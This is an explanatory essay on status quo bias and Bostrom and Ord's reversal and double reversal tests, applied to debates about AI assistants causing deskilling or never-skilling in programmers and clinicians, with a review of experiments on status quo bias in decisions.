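# Status quo bias and reversal tests in arguments about how AI should change human capacities

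## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer an option because it is the present state of affairs. Psychologists and economists have looked for it mostly in choices about investments, consumer goods and public services, and philosophers have asked whether it also affects moral opinions about changing human beings. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, argued that it may explain much of the opposition to raising human intelligence by genetic engineering. To check for the bias, they proposed the reversal test, in which anyone who rejects a change in one direction should say whether the opposite change would be better and, if not, why the present level is the right one. The test also applies to artificial intelligence, because AI systems may weaken some human abilities and strengthen others, and people object to both.

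Suppose a programmer starts using an AI coding assistant. She describes what she wants, the assistant writes the code, and she moves on once she sees that it runs. She finishes her work faster than before. A year later the service goes down for a day, and she can no longer do alone what she used to do easily. She has forgotten how the main libraries work, and when she reads an error message she doesn't know where to look. Nobody forced this on her, and her output has never been higher. What, if anything, is wrong with it?

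She might instead use a tutoring tool that sets her exercises and leaves her to write the code. After a year, she programs better without it than she ever did before. Whether the objection to the assistant also applies to the tutor depends on the reason for the objection. If the reason was that the assistant left her unable to cope when the service failed, it doesn't apply to the tutor and even counts in the tutor's favour. If the reason was that a machine had altered a human mind that was all right as it was, it applies to the tutor too, and the objector must explain what was so good about the amount of skill she happened to have.

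Some evidence supports parts of the first story. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had developers work with an unfamiliar programming library, and those with an AI assistant understood it less well afterwards than those without one. One junior developer in the interview study *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) expects to "never be as good at programming as someone who grew up without artificial intelligence". OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. People also use it more often and for more kinds of tasks over time, according to the company's own data in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

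### Unaided ability and assisted performance

The programmer's *unaided ability* is how well she does a task without AI. Her *assisted performance* is how well she and the assistant do it together. Assisted performance can rise while unaided ability falls. For example, when she first installs the assistant, she might be able to fix ten bugs a week alone and fourteen with its help. After a year of handing it nearly everything, she might fix eighteen a week with it but be able to fix only seven alone. Her manager, who counts fixed bugs, would see only an improvement.

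"Unaided" here means without AI but with everything else a programmer ordinarily has, including a compiler, a search engine and colleagues. The developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* say that before AI they settled technical doubts through documentation, forums and more experienced co-workers.

One quantity also doesn't have to fall when the other rises. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI acted as an "exoskeleton" for non-technical consultants doing data science. The consultants could do more with AI, but the extra ability did not persist once they lost access. That result does not imply that they lost any skill they had before. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, distinguishes people who use AI in place of practice from people who use it to get more out of practice. A programmer from each group can submit the same work, though only the one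 from the second group is improving.

Because the work looks the same, ordinary records are a poor guide to skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock–formation gap" in the data that companies collect on AI use. These data show people applying skills they already have, but show much less about whether they are acquiring new ones. Controlled experiments can test people with the AI switched off, but not at the scale of current AI use. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, raises the same problem for medicine, where a doctor's good results with an AI may hide worse results without it, and proposes periodically testing clinicians with the AI off.

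The two quantities are also connected. Someone who has to check an assistant's code must be able to read and debug code, so a fall in unaided ability can eventually lower assisted performance too. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, code reading and grasp of concepts because they regard these as the skills a person needs to catch a machine's mistakes. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, says in Pillay (2026), *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, an article in *Time*, that "we're killing the path to become an expert" while assuming that there will be experts to operate the systems. How much this matters depends on how often an assistant makes mistakes that only a skilled person would notice, which will differ between systems and tasks.

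### What can happen to a skill

*Cognitive offloading* is using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. The psychology review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines it more strictly as physical action that changes how much information a person must process to do a task. Its examples are tilting one's head to make sense of a rotated image and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The definition does not imply that offloading weakens a skill.

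People can now offload more kinds of thinking, though. As Pillay points out, people used notebooks for some remembering, calculators for some arithmetic and maps for some navigation, but they can also have an AI system summarise, generate ideas and make decisions. Greengrass singles out one step as especially risky and calls it metacognitive offloading, in which the person stops judging whether the reasoning is adequate and whether the machine's answer fits the case. A programmer who relies on an AI assistant for syntax has offloaded some memory, and if she also stops checking whether its code is right, she has offloaded the supervision too.

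*Deskilling* is losing a skill through lack of practice. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start. The programmer in the opening case has been deskilled. A student who learned to program with the same assistant from the first day might be just as weak without it, but would not have lost any skill. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment are closer to the student, because they were using the library for the first time.

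Writers on medical training disagree somewhat about who is at risk of never-skilling and who is at risk of deskilling. *AI In Dental Education*, following an article in *Nature Medicine*, places never-skilling in the formative years and deskilling among experienced clinicians. Greengrass thinks never-skilling can also happen to a senior doctor, when a condition is unfamiliar and the AI supplies the diagnosis before the doctor has worked through the alternatives. A single test without AI may not tell the two apart, since both people fail it. Greengrass predicts that retraining would tell them apart, because a person who once had the skill should recover it faster than a person who never had it can learn it.

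The distinction also changes the argument, because a complaint about loss applies only to the programmer. If something has gone wrong for the student, it must be the level she ends up at or an opportunity she missed. Someone who minds the programmer's decline a great deal but hardly minds the student's condition may be responding to the programmer's higher starting point.

*Augmentation* is a hopeful term with several meanings. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* uses it for AI that takes over the routine extraction and summarising of data, so that doctors have more attention left for complex judgements and for talking with patients. Augmentation in this sense concerns how well doctors perform with AI's help, and their unaided ability may rise, fall or stay the same. The philosopher Andy Clark describes a stronger version to Pillay, "mutual amplification",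 in which better prompts draw better answers out of the system and those answers lead to better prompts. The tutor in the opening case instead raises what the programmer can do alone, which is closer to the enhancement that Bostrom and Ord had in mind.

### Two definitions of status quo bias

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo", so a rational preference for the status quo does not count. People who have just received a mug tend to refuse to swap it for chocolate of similar appeal. Bostrom and Ord do not assume that this is status quo bias, because the owners may have grown fond of their mugs, and fondness need not be an error. They are concerned with the mistaken judgement that one outcome is better than another because it is the present one. In ethics, they add, evaluators cannot justify such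 a judgement by saying that they like the way things are, although other people's feelings about a change do count among its consequences.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), the philosopher Jacob Nebel defines status quo bias as a disposition to prefer some state of affairs because it is the status quo, and treats whether that disposition is rational as a separate question. Nebel's example is New Coke. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. American consumers rebelled because they objected to the withdrawal of the old formula, not because they disliked the taste. They showed status quo bias in Nebel's sense, but it does not follow that they were being foolish.

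The word "because" in Nebel's definition refers to a motive, which the person may be unaware of and which may be one of several. If she would stop preferring the outcome on learning that it was not the status quo, that is good evidence of the motive. Nebel claims that some preferences of this kind rest on a deeper reason that exists only when the outcome is the status quo, without claiming that being the status quo is itself a reason for anything.

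The counterfactual distinguishes two objectors who sound alike in the programmer's case. One wants her to be able to fix ten bugs a week alone because services fail and assistants make mistakes. This objector would want the same for a programmer who had never been able to fix more than seven, so the preference shows no status quo bias on either definition. The other objector would have been content with seven if seven had always been normal, and minds only the departure from ten. Nebel would call this status quo bias and then ask whether anything justifies it, whereas Bostrom and Ord would call it that only if they were satisfied that nothing does. Nebel's usage is more convenient in disputes about AI because an objector can admit to the bias and still defend the preference. In Nebel's terms, Bostrom and Ord are concerned with *irrational* status quo bias.

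The status quo is not always obvious. Nebel notes that a Coca-Cola drinker may be attached to the brand more than to the taste, so a single change can preserve one status quo while breaking another. For the programmer in the opening case, the status quo might be the skill she had before the assistant arrived, or the way she has worked with it for the past year. Many people now entering programming have only worked with AI, so for them a rule against it would be the change. Status quo bias could therefore lead an older developer to oppose the assistant and a younger one to oppose its removal.

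### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about AI and human skill often treat three questions as one: whether AI changes a capacity, whether the change is bad, and whether an AI system should act to prevent it.

Whether AI changes a capacity is a factual question that opinion surveys cannot settle. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of the developers surveyed named skill degradation as a challenge, but the study cautions that such answers do not establish a measurable change in ability. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the field evidence, concludes that people are often more capable when working with AI, and that whether their abilities decline without it is still disputed. The answer also depends on what "capacity" means. Sam Gilbert, a cognition researcher at University College London, points out to Pillay that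 maps removed much of the incentive to memorise routes without reducing people's ability to do so. If coding is similar, the programmer is out of practice, and a few weeks of work without the assistant might restore her skill.

Whether the change is bad is a question of value that measuring skill cannot answer alone. Engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that with AI they spend less effort breaking problems into parts and use the debugger less. The study leaves open whether breaking problems down is an important skill for someone directing an AI. If it is not, its decline may be no worse than the decline of mental arithmetic among accountants. *Brainrot* (2026) treats deskilling as a neglected risk of AI, through which a person might lose control over her own skills, the ability to work independently, and the meaning she finds in mastering something.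 A perfectly reliable assistant would make the loss of independence matter less in practice, but it would not help someone who had enjoyed being good at her job. Status quo bias enters the dispute mainly through judgements about which level of a skill is right.

Whether an AI system should act to prevent the change is a design question. An *aligned system* is an AI system that acts in keeping with what people intend and value, but intentions and values can conflict. Suppose the programmer asks for a working function by five o'clock. She intends to have the function, but she may also value remaining a competent programmer. An assistant that makes her attempt the function first serves that value but serves her intention less well, and the definition does not settle which should take priority. Greengrass proposes a compromise for medicine, in which the system asks a doctor for provisional diagnoses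 before it gives its own answer. The parts of the scheme that track the doctor's development over time are optional.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the next. Someone can believe that the programmer is losing her skill and that this is bad for her, but still hold that the choice is hers, or that her employer should set aside days without the assistant. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the loss in general can still want the assistant to guard against it for a user who has asked it to.

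## How the reversal test and the double reversal test work

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to help people judge whether a change in a human capacity would be good or bad. They imagined a medically safe and affordable way of raising intelligence, such as genetic engineering, and asked only whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance, setting aside moral rules that might forbid it whatever its results. They did not assume that intelligence is a single ability, and they expected the argument to work just as well for memory, verbal fluency or musical talent.

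Nobody can calculate whether changing a human capacity would be good overall. Researchers might understand the biological effects well and still be unable to predict the social and political ones, and even a person who could foresee every consequence might not know whether to welcome them all. Bostrom and Ord compare the problem to deciding whether to marry or whether to back a major social reform. People make these decisions partly on intuition, which bias can distort. They argue that removing a strong bias will sometimes improve a judgement more than collecting more facts.

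The critics Bostrom and Ord had in mind worried, among other things, that cleverer people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent deadlier weapons, and that the enhanced might oppress everyone else. Some doubted that there would be any benefit, because intelligence helps a person get ahead of others and nobody gets ahead if everyone has more of it. Supporters of enhancement found this opposition puzzling, since nearly everyone approves of education, which also makes people think better. They suspected the critics of a bias against novelty, but the critics could just as easily suspect them of a bias in its favour. Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to decide between the two sets of intuitions.

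### The test and the rarity of local optima

In the reversal test, someone who thinks that a safe increase in intelligence would make the world worse also considers a safe decrease. Most critics would reject that as well. They then have to believe that human intelligence, which could have been higher or lower, happens to be at a level from which any small change makes things worse. This is called a *local optimum*, and it need not be the best level overall.

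The reversal test applies to any *parameter*, a quantity that can go up or down. If someone thinks that moving the parameter in one direction would have bad consequences overall, she then considers moving it in the other direction. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why no change to the parameter could improve matters. If she can't, Bostrom and Ord say, there is reason to suspect her of status quo bias.

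The burden of justification falls on the critic because local optima are usually rare. Imagine a parameter with 100 possible values, two of which are peaks. If chance alone set the present value, it would be a peak 2% of the time. At the other 98 values, a step in at least one direction would do no harm and would usually do some good. A critic who rejects both steps is claiming that the present value is one of the two peaks, so it is fair to ask her for a reason.

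The 2% figure assumes that there are few peaks. If the goodness of the consequences rose and fell erratically, so that forty of the hundred values were peaks, the figure would be 40%. It also assumes that how good a value is has no effect on whether it is the present one, which is often false. A cook who has adjusted the salt in her soup for ten years is probably right to refuse to use more or less. Even if nobody learns anything, the present values will cluster around the peaks if the variants that do worse tend to die out.

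Even a modest chance of such tuning makes a peak much more likely. Let *s* be the probability that some process has brought the parameter to a peak, and suppose its value is otherwise random. The probability that the present value is a peak is then *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.02. This is 51% if *s* is one half, and about 12% if *s* is only one tenth, which is still six times the original 2%. A critic can therefore greatly strengthen her case by pointing to a believable process of tuning, as long as the process favoured what she values. A food company may have tuned the salt in its soup as carefully as the cook did, but it did so for sales, which gives its customers no reason to think the amount is healthy.

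The size of the proposed change matters too. If the present value is 25 and the nearest peak is at 30, moving up to 28 would be an improvement, but moving up to 45 might overshoot the peak and end somewhere worse than 25, and moving down to 5 might also be worse. Someone who rejects both large moves need not think that 25 is the best value, only that there is a peak somewhere between 5 and 45. If two peaks lay at random among the hundred values, the chance of finding at least one in that range would be about 65%. Bostrom and Ord accept in a footnote that this makes the test less conclusive for very large changes.

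### Four ways to justify the present level

Bostrom and Ord expect people to meet the burden in many cases. They discuss four ways of doing so and argue that none succeeds for safe and affordable cognitive enhancement.

One defence appeals to evolutionary adaptation. The average ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to a local optimum, because natural selection would have removed ratios that worked badly. The burden of proof therefore moves back to anyone who says the human heart is too small. Bostrom and Ord say this defence works when four conditions all hold. The trait must play the same role now as it did among our Pleistocene ancestors, its advantages and disadvantages must trade off as they did then, evolution must have had time to find the best value, and the trait must contribute to well-being in the same way it contributed to reproduction.

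They think that intelligence fails these conditions. Literacy, numeracy and long concentration on abstract material are valuable in modern life but mattered little on the savanna. A larger brain needed more food and made birth more dangerous, but food is now easy to get and surgeons can perform caesarean sections. Some useful combinations of genes may also never have evolved, especially those that do harm until the whole combination is in place. And reproductive success is not the same as a good life. A capacity for cruelty may have helped some of our ancestors to leave descendants, but it is disastrous for human welfare.

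Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, extends the evolutionary defence of a trait to people's reluctance to change it. People who understood little about the indirect effects of a change generally did better by leaving things alone, so the unease that many feel about change may contain practical wisdom they cannot put into words. On this view, a person's failure to explain her reluctance is not conclusive evidence of a mistake. Bostrom and Ord can agree, since they treat the failure only as grounds for suspicion. Janhonen's argument supports caution about change in general, and especially about rapid change. It gives no special reason to think that today's level of intelligence is the right one, because it would have applied equally well if the level had been lower.

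*Transition costs* allow a critic to defend the status quo without claiming that it is best. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than the units used in the United States, but the costs of switching might outweigh the benefits. Raising intelligence would also bring transition costs. Schools might have to rewrite their curricula, some games would become too easy, and children who were much cleverer than their parents might clash with them. Bostrom and Ord reply that these costs occur once, while the benefits continue. If a change costs 100 units at the start and brings 5 units of benefit a year, the benefits equal the cost after twenty years. They add that schools already rewrite curricula for trivial reasons, and that some children are already cleverer than their parents, yet nobody wishes those children were less clever. Still, nobody can identify and measure every cost, so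 the final judgement is again partly intuitive and open to the same bias. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test partly to deal with this problem.

A critic may also appeal to risk, admitting that the present level is probably not optimal but fearing that a change would lead to something much worse. Bostrom and Ord reply that a change could also bring unexpected gains, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. For example, a change with a 90% chance of gaining 10 units and a 10% chance of losing 100 would probably turn out well, but its expected value is 9 − 10 = −1.

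They think the balance goes the other way for intelligence. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen modern technology, let alone literature and music, and we may be similarly unable to foresee what minds better than ours would make possible. Greater intelligence might also help people prevent pandemics and notice dangers that nobody yet understands, so even a very risk-averse person has to count the risks it would remove. The example is persuasive about gains that are hard to imagine, but it is a single case chosen because it went well, so it is not evidence of how often such changes go well.

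The remaining defence comes from *person-affecting ethics*, which holds that we ought to benefit people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide, but that we have no general moral reason to create additional people with excellent lives. Someone who holds this view might see no reason to bring cleverer people into existence, or to turn existing people into very different ones. Bostrom and Ord answer that it would be hard to deny that selecting embryos with disorders that cause severe cognitive disability is a bad idea. They argue that the reasons against doing so may also be reasons to select for higher intelligence. For instance, a more capable generation might benefit existing people by inventing cures and supporting them in old age.

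The argument is simpler for people who are already alive. Almost everyone would think it foolish to eat lead paint to become less intelligent, and anyone who agrees should either welcome becoming slightly more intelligent or explain why their present level is the right one. Bostrom and Ord concede that a radical enhancement might replace someone with a different person, which could be bad for the original. But they point out that children also change profoundly as they grow up and that we don't think this is bad for them. The comparison helps less than it seems to, because children grow into a kind of adult life that we already know and value, whereas a radical enhancement might lead to a life that nobody has lived.

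### What it means to fail the test

Someone who has no answer of this or any other kind fails the test. Bostrom and Ord argue that psychological experiments give a general reason to suspect that status quo bias affects moral judgements. If a person changes her mind after taking the test, they infer that bias had affected her earlier judgement. This inference seems a little hasty. She may have changed her mind because the question reminded her of benefits she had overlooked, or because she was embarrassed at having nothing to say.

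Nebel restates the test so that it applies to preferences as well as to beliefs about consequences, and describes it as a fallible guide. Failing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the bias. A nurse might fail because she can't express her sound reason for objecting to a new rota, while a colleague who simply dislikes change might pass by repeating a respectable argument from a newspaper. Nebel also lists considerations that often justify keeping the status quo, such as the mental effort of deciding. A cyclist may sensibly take the same route every day to avoid that effort, although a better route may exist. Critics of status quo bias would not accept something's long existence, or the money already spent on it, as a reason to keep it, though Nebel goes on to argue that existing things of value may deserve some loyalty.

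The test alone never shows that a change would be good. In the example with a hundred values, a critic who rejects both directions for no reason is right two times in a hundred. In the other cases, some small change would usually be an improvement, but the test does not show which one. Bostrom and Ord conclude that more intelligence would be better by combining the test with the judgement, shared by almost everyone, that less would be worse. Where people have no firm view about either direction, as they might about the average strength of people's sense of smell, the test gives no recommendation.

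The burden falls only on people who have reached a conclusion. A person who says "I don't know what a rise in intelligence would do, so I wouldn't start now" has made a practical decision under uncertainty, not a judgment that a rise would be bad, and the appropriate reply is to discuss the evidence with her. Without this restriction, anyone who imagined a new technology could demand that the public prove it harmful, when we ordinarily expect the person who proposes something to make the case for it.

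### The poisoned water

The *double reversal test* begins with a story in which a hazardous chemical has contaminated the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other water. It will cause mild brain damage throughout the population. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by exactly enough to offset the damage. Bostrom and Ord think people should obviously take it.

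Many years later the chemical is about to disappear, and people's brains will slowly recover. The therapy is permanent, so if nobody does anything, everyone will become more intelligent than people were before the disaster. Bostrom and Ord call it absurd to prevent this by putting poison in the water or having surgery. Letting intelligence rise has the same consequences as enhancing a population that was never poisoned, so they conclude that this enhancement would be good as well.

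The general version of the double reversal test is for someone who thinks that raising a parameter and lowering it would both be bad. She imagines that a natural factor is about to move the parameter, and asks whether people should intervene to hold it steady. If she thinks they should, she then imagines that the natural factor is about to vanish, and asks whether people should undo their intervention. If she thinks they should not, Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a "strong prima facie case" for the intervention even if the natural factor had never appeared. A prima facie case holds unless something outweighs it.

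"Status quo" can mean the present level of the parameter or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. These are usually the same, because human intelligence will stay roughly where it is unless someone acts. They differ in the story because the poison lowers intelligence, for example from an original level of 100 to 90.

| Stage of the story | Level if nobody intervenes | Level if people intervene |
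|---|---|---|
| The poison arrives | 90 | 100, through gene therapy |
| The poison disappears | 110 | 100, through new poison or surgery |

A person attached to the present level would intervene both times, while a person attached to leaving things alone would not intervene either time. Most people would presumably take the therapy and refuse the poison, so neither attachment explains both of their choices. They choose the higher level each time. Someone who makes those two choices but still opposes enhancement in the ordinary case, where not intervening keeps the present level, needs to explain the difference.

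Bostrom and Ord think this version answers all four defences above, because a person who judges it wrong to undo the therapy has already taken evolution, transition costs, risk and person-affecting ethics into account. They are largely right about risk. Nobody has lived at level 110 before the poison disappears, so anyone who lets intelligence rise is accepting the unknown social effects of a cleverer population. The therapy's own risks are less uncertain, since people have years of experience with it by then. Bostrom and Ord can ignore this difference only because they assumed from the start that the therapy was medically safe.

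The double reversal test accounts for only some transition costs. Schools would have to adapt to cleverer children in either world, and the test includes that adjustment. It leaves out the cost of the therapy, because the poisoned population has already paid for it to avoid brain damage and need not pay again to reach 110. A population that was never poisoned would still have to buy the therapy, run the clinics and persuade people to attend. If that cost 100 units and the extra intelligence were worth 80, the first population would be right to keep the enhancement after the poison had gone, and the second would be right not to buy it. The original story assumes that the therapy is affordable, which makes this gap small. For a real proposal, whether the benefits justify the transition costs may be the main dispute, and the double test can distract people from it.

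Some readers may refuse to undo the therapy by poisoning the water simply because poisoning is repulsive, whatever it does to average intelligence. Bostrom and Ord accept that the two scenarios may differ in ways unrelated to consequences, such as the difference between acting and allowing, but they were discussing only consequences. A milder version would replace the permanent therapy with a daily pill. Once the poison had gone, people could return to an average of 100 by no longer taking the pill. If most of them wanted to keep taking it, it would be much clearer that they valued the extra intelligence and were not just recoiling from poison.

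Bostrom and Ord consider the further reply that direct enhancement would set a precedent, while a therapy against poison would not. They answer that a critic would have to show both that direct enhancement is significantly more likely to lead to further enhancement, and that further enhancement would be bad. They also imagine that new poisons keep arriving and disappearing, and that people respond each time as before, so the level climbs from 100 to 110, then to 120, and so on. They ask at which point people should refuse the therapy or preserve the poison. This question is hard for the critic to answer, but our intuitions probably deserve less trust with each round, since they concern people less and less like us.

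### When the present level survives

Height is Bostrom and Ord's example of a parameter that people may reasonably leave alone. Making everyone four inches taller would have no obvious benefit, and it would have costs because existing clothes, vehicles and houses fit people of the present height. Someone who rejects both an increase and a decrease can therefore pass the test by pointing to transition costs.

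She can also pass the double reversal test. If some natural factor were about to make everyone shorter, people might have reason to take growth hormone to stay the same height. When the factor disappeared, they might have reason to stop taking it. Undoing the intervention is reasonable in this case, so the example gives no reason to make people taller. Bostrom and Ord say that the example is not realistic. Average height has risen in the real world because people eat better, and a programme to halt the rise would do more harm than the minor inconveniences of extra height, such as low doorways.

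The philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the reversal test in another way. He opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks it is good for us to be "open to the unbidden", roughly meaning that we accept in our children what we did not choose. Bostrom and Ord take the relevant parameter to be how much control parents have over what their children are like. Parents already influence this through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy, embryo screening and upbringing. Someone who opposes more control should say whether less would be better, and Sandel seems to think it would. His view does not treat the present amount as special, so the test gives no reason to suspect status quo bias. The view may still be wrong, but its opponents would have to show that by arguing about parenthood, not bias.

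The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the reversal test to its own views. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the Council expressed many doubts about extending the healthy human lifespan, then wondered whether the same doubts implied that people already live too long. Its members said they would not favour shorter lives but did not consider the present average ideal either. Bostrom and Ord complain that the Council then dropped the subject. If its members thought both longer and shorter lives would be worse, they owed their readers an explanation.

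The reversal test is harder to apply to objections about inequality. Suppose that only the rich could afford enhancement, and someone objects that this would widen the gap between rich and poor. In the reverse case, the rich suffer slight brain damage. That would narrow the gap, but few people would call it an improvement. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the objector must explain why the present intelligence of the rich is best for society. They admit in a footnote that this argument fails for people in the middle. If three people are equally well off, making one of them either better or worse off creates inequality. Equality is at a local optimum in that case, so a critic who cares about it can answer the test. She would still have to show that the loss of equality outweighs the benefit to the person who gains.

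### Objections to the test

Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, replied to Bostrom and Ord, who had quoted one of Birch's earlier articles as an example of scepticism about enhancement. Birch doubts that traits such as intelligence lie on a continuous scale, and argues that a rise and a fall in such a trait might be bad for unrelated reasons. For example, enhancing people might threaten equality, while deliberately impairing them would threaten justice. But the test doesn't require the same explanation for both, so a critic who can give separate reasons against a rise and a fall has answered it. Birch's own reasons may not be good enough, though, since an enhancement that everyone received equally would not obviously threaten equality.

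Birch has a stronger point about the judgements that people bring to the test. We may think it good to be clever only because our present society rewards cleverness. If so, supporters of enhancement are also relying on the status quo. Birch adds that the present is a process and not a fixed point on a scale. If a capacity is already rising or falling, its present level differs from the level it will reach if nobody intervenes, even without the poisoned water of the double reversal test. Anyone who defends "the status quo" then has to say which of the two she means.

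The test also treats a person as a set of separate quantities that someone could adjust one at a time. Janhonen objects that psychological and social variables are closely interconnected. To see why this matters, take two abilities, *x* and *y*, that are useful only when they roughly match, such as storing memories and finding the right one. Let the value of having both be *x* + *y* − 5(*x* − *y*)². When both are at 50, the value is 100. Raising *x* alone to 51 lowers the value to 96, and lowering *x* alone to 49 lowers it to 94, so a person who considers *x* by itself is right to reject both changes. The same is true wherever the two abilities match, so local optima need not be rare for a parameter that depends on others. But raising both abilities to 51 increases the value to 102, so the critic's reason for not changing *x* alone is also a reason to change *x* and *y* together. A more radical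 critic would deny that a human life divides into parameters at all, and the test can't be applied to traits for which that is true.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify the test and clarify the burden of proof, that they missed a way of meeting that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they believe. Bostrom and Ord's wording supports the complaint about the burden, since they sometimes ask for a "good reason" to think that the present level is a local optimum and sometimes for a "convincing argument" or a "strong justification". Asking only for a good reason seems right if the aim is to detect bias. A critic can show that she isn't biased by giving a reason that would have persuaded her whatever the present level had been, even if it falls well short of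 proving that this level is best.

The answer that attempts can backfire does not fit easily among the four. A critic might agree that people would be better off trusting one another more, but oppose a government campaign to increase trust because she expects people to resent it and become more suspicious. She would also oppose a campaign to reduce trust, but rejecting both does not imply that she thinks the present amount is ideal. Bostrom and Ord's wording of the test moves from a *proposal* to change a parameter to the *change* itself, and the test would be fairer to her if it kept the two separate. Their main example avoids this difficulty because they assume a method that works.

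The test also cannot settle a disagreement about risk. Suppose two people agree that an enhancement would bring a gain of 10 if it went well and a loss of 100 if it went badly. If one puts the chance of failure at 5%, the enhancement's expected value by that estimate is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. If the other puts it at 20%, the expected value is 8 − 20 = −12. The second person has a good explanation for opposing the change, and both need evidence about how often such enhancements fail. Status quo bias might have inflated the second person's estimate, but applying the test again would not reveal it.

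Hofmann (2019), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, doubts that status quo bias influences attitudes to new technology as much as its critics claim, and describes an opposite "progress bias" towards unwarranted optimism. The reversal test cannot detect progress bias. Someone who wants more of every ability, at every level and for no particular reason, never rejects both an increase and a decrease, so the test never requires her to justify her view. Hofmann proposes a separate test for such people.

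## Experiments on whether people favour the status quo

Hofmann questions how far status quo bias affects attitudes to new technology, which is partly a question for psychologists. Bostrom and Ord suspect bias when someone fails the reversal test because experiments have found status quo bias in other kinds of decision. Only a few experiments have studied anything close to judgements about human capacities.

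### Labelling an option as the status quo

For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one question, some students imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Others read that the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and that changing the investment would cost almost nothing. Each student saw only one version of each question, so nobody could notice the difference and correct for it.

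Students tended to choose an option most often when it was the status quo, less often when the question mentioned no status quo, and least often when something else was the status quo. This exact order held for 46 of the 66 options. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if a share *N* of people choose an option when there is no status quo, the share rises to 0.17 + 0.83*N* when the option is the status quo and falls to 0.83*N* when another option is. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, making one the status quo would therefore split them about 59 to 41 in its favour. Unpopular options gain the most. An option that 10% of people would otherwise choose rises to 25% when it is the status quo, while one that 90% would choose rises only to 92%.

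One of the questions, like the reversal test, concerned how much of something there should be. Students played a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and its farmers during a drought. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when the previous commissioner had given it 300,000. The previous allocation influenced their choices, but they still moved a long way from it.

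The evidence was weaker when students created the status quo themselves. They chose which aircraft to lease for an imaginary airline in one year, then chose again for the next year under a different economic forecast. Their first choice clearly influenced the second in only two of the task's four versions. No money depended on any of the answers, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger in real life, where people have lived with their choices and may have defended them to others.

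### Health plans and power cuts

The researchers also looked at the health plans of Harvard University's employees. Only about 3% of employees changed plan each year. That could mean people liked what they had, so the researchers compared long-standing members with people of the same age who had just joined and had no plan to keep. Among those aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the oldest plan, compared with 23% of new members. The gap was as wide in the other age groups. Some long-standing members may have had good reason to stay, because the oldest plan let them choose their doctor and they might not have wanted to lose that doctor. When a cheaper version of that plan appeared, 466 people moved to it within a year.

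Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied how much households valued a reliable electricity supply. They surveyed two groups of Californian customers, one of which had far fewer power cuts than the other, and offered both the same six combinations of reliability and price. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, report the results:

| Customers | Chose their own present service | Chose the other group's service |
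|---|---|---|
| Reliable supply | 60.2% | 5.7%, with rates 30% lower |
| Unreliable supply | 58.3% | 5.8%, with rates 30% higher |

The two groups differed little in income or electricity use. But households were not randomly assigned to them, and Kahneman and colleagues accept that people with frequent power cuts may have learned to cope with them. A household that owns a camping stove and candles loses less in a power cut, so it has less reason to pay for a better supply. A survey of people who have used AI at work for years would have the same problem. They might want to keep it because they are attached to the status quo, or because they have arranged their work so that they now need it.

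### The replication and the car colours

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with American adults recruited online. They ran two rounds, with 311 and 316 participants, and registered their plans in advance. Repeating the questions was worthwhile because many of the original groups were small. They calculated that the 1988 study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported.

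Three of the four scenarios gave the same general result as before. The effect was most consistent when participants divided a government budget between safer cars and safer roads. Even for the option with the weakest effect in the first round, the odds of someone choosing it were about two and a half times as high when it was the status quo as when another option was. That would raise a share of 20% to about 38%. The effect also appeared for job offers from colleges and, less strongly, for the inherited investments, where the results for the two companies' shares were not statistically significant.

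The result of the fourth scenario did not replicate. In this scenario, participants had ordered a car, and a dealer had told them two days earlier that one in a particular colour was available. In the 1988 study, people chose every colour more often when it was the status quo. In the new study, no colour had this advantage consistently across the two rounds, and in the second round people chose silver-blue slightly less often when it was the status quo.

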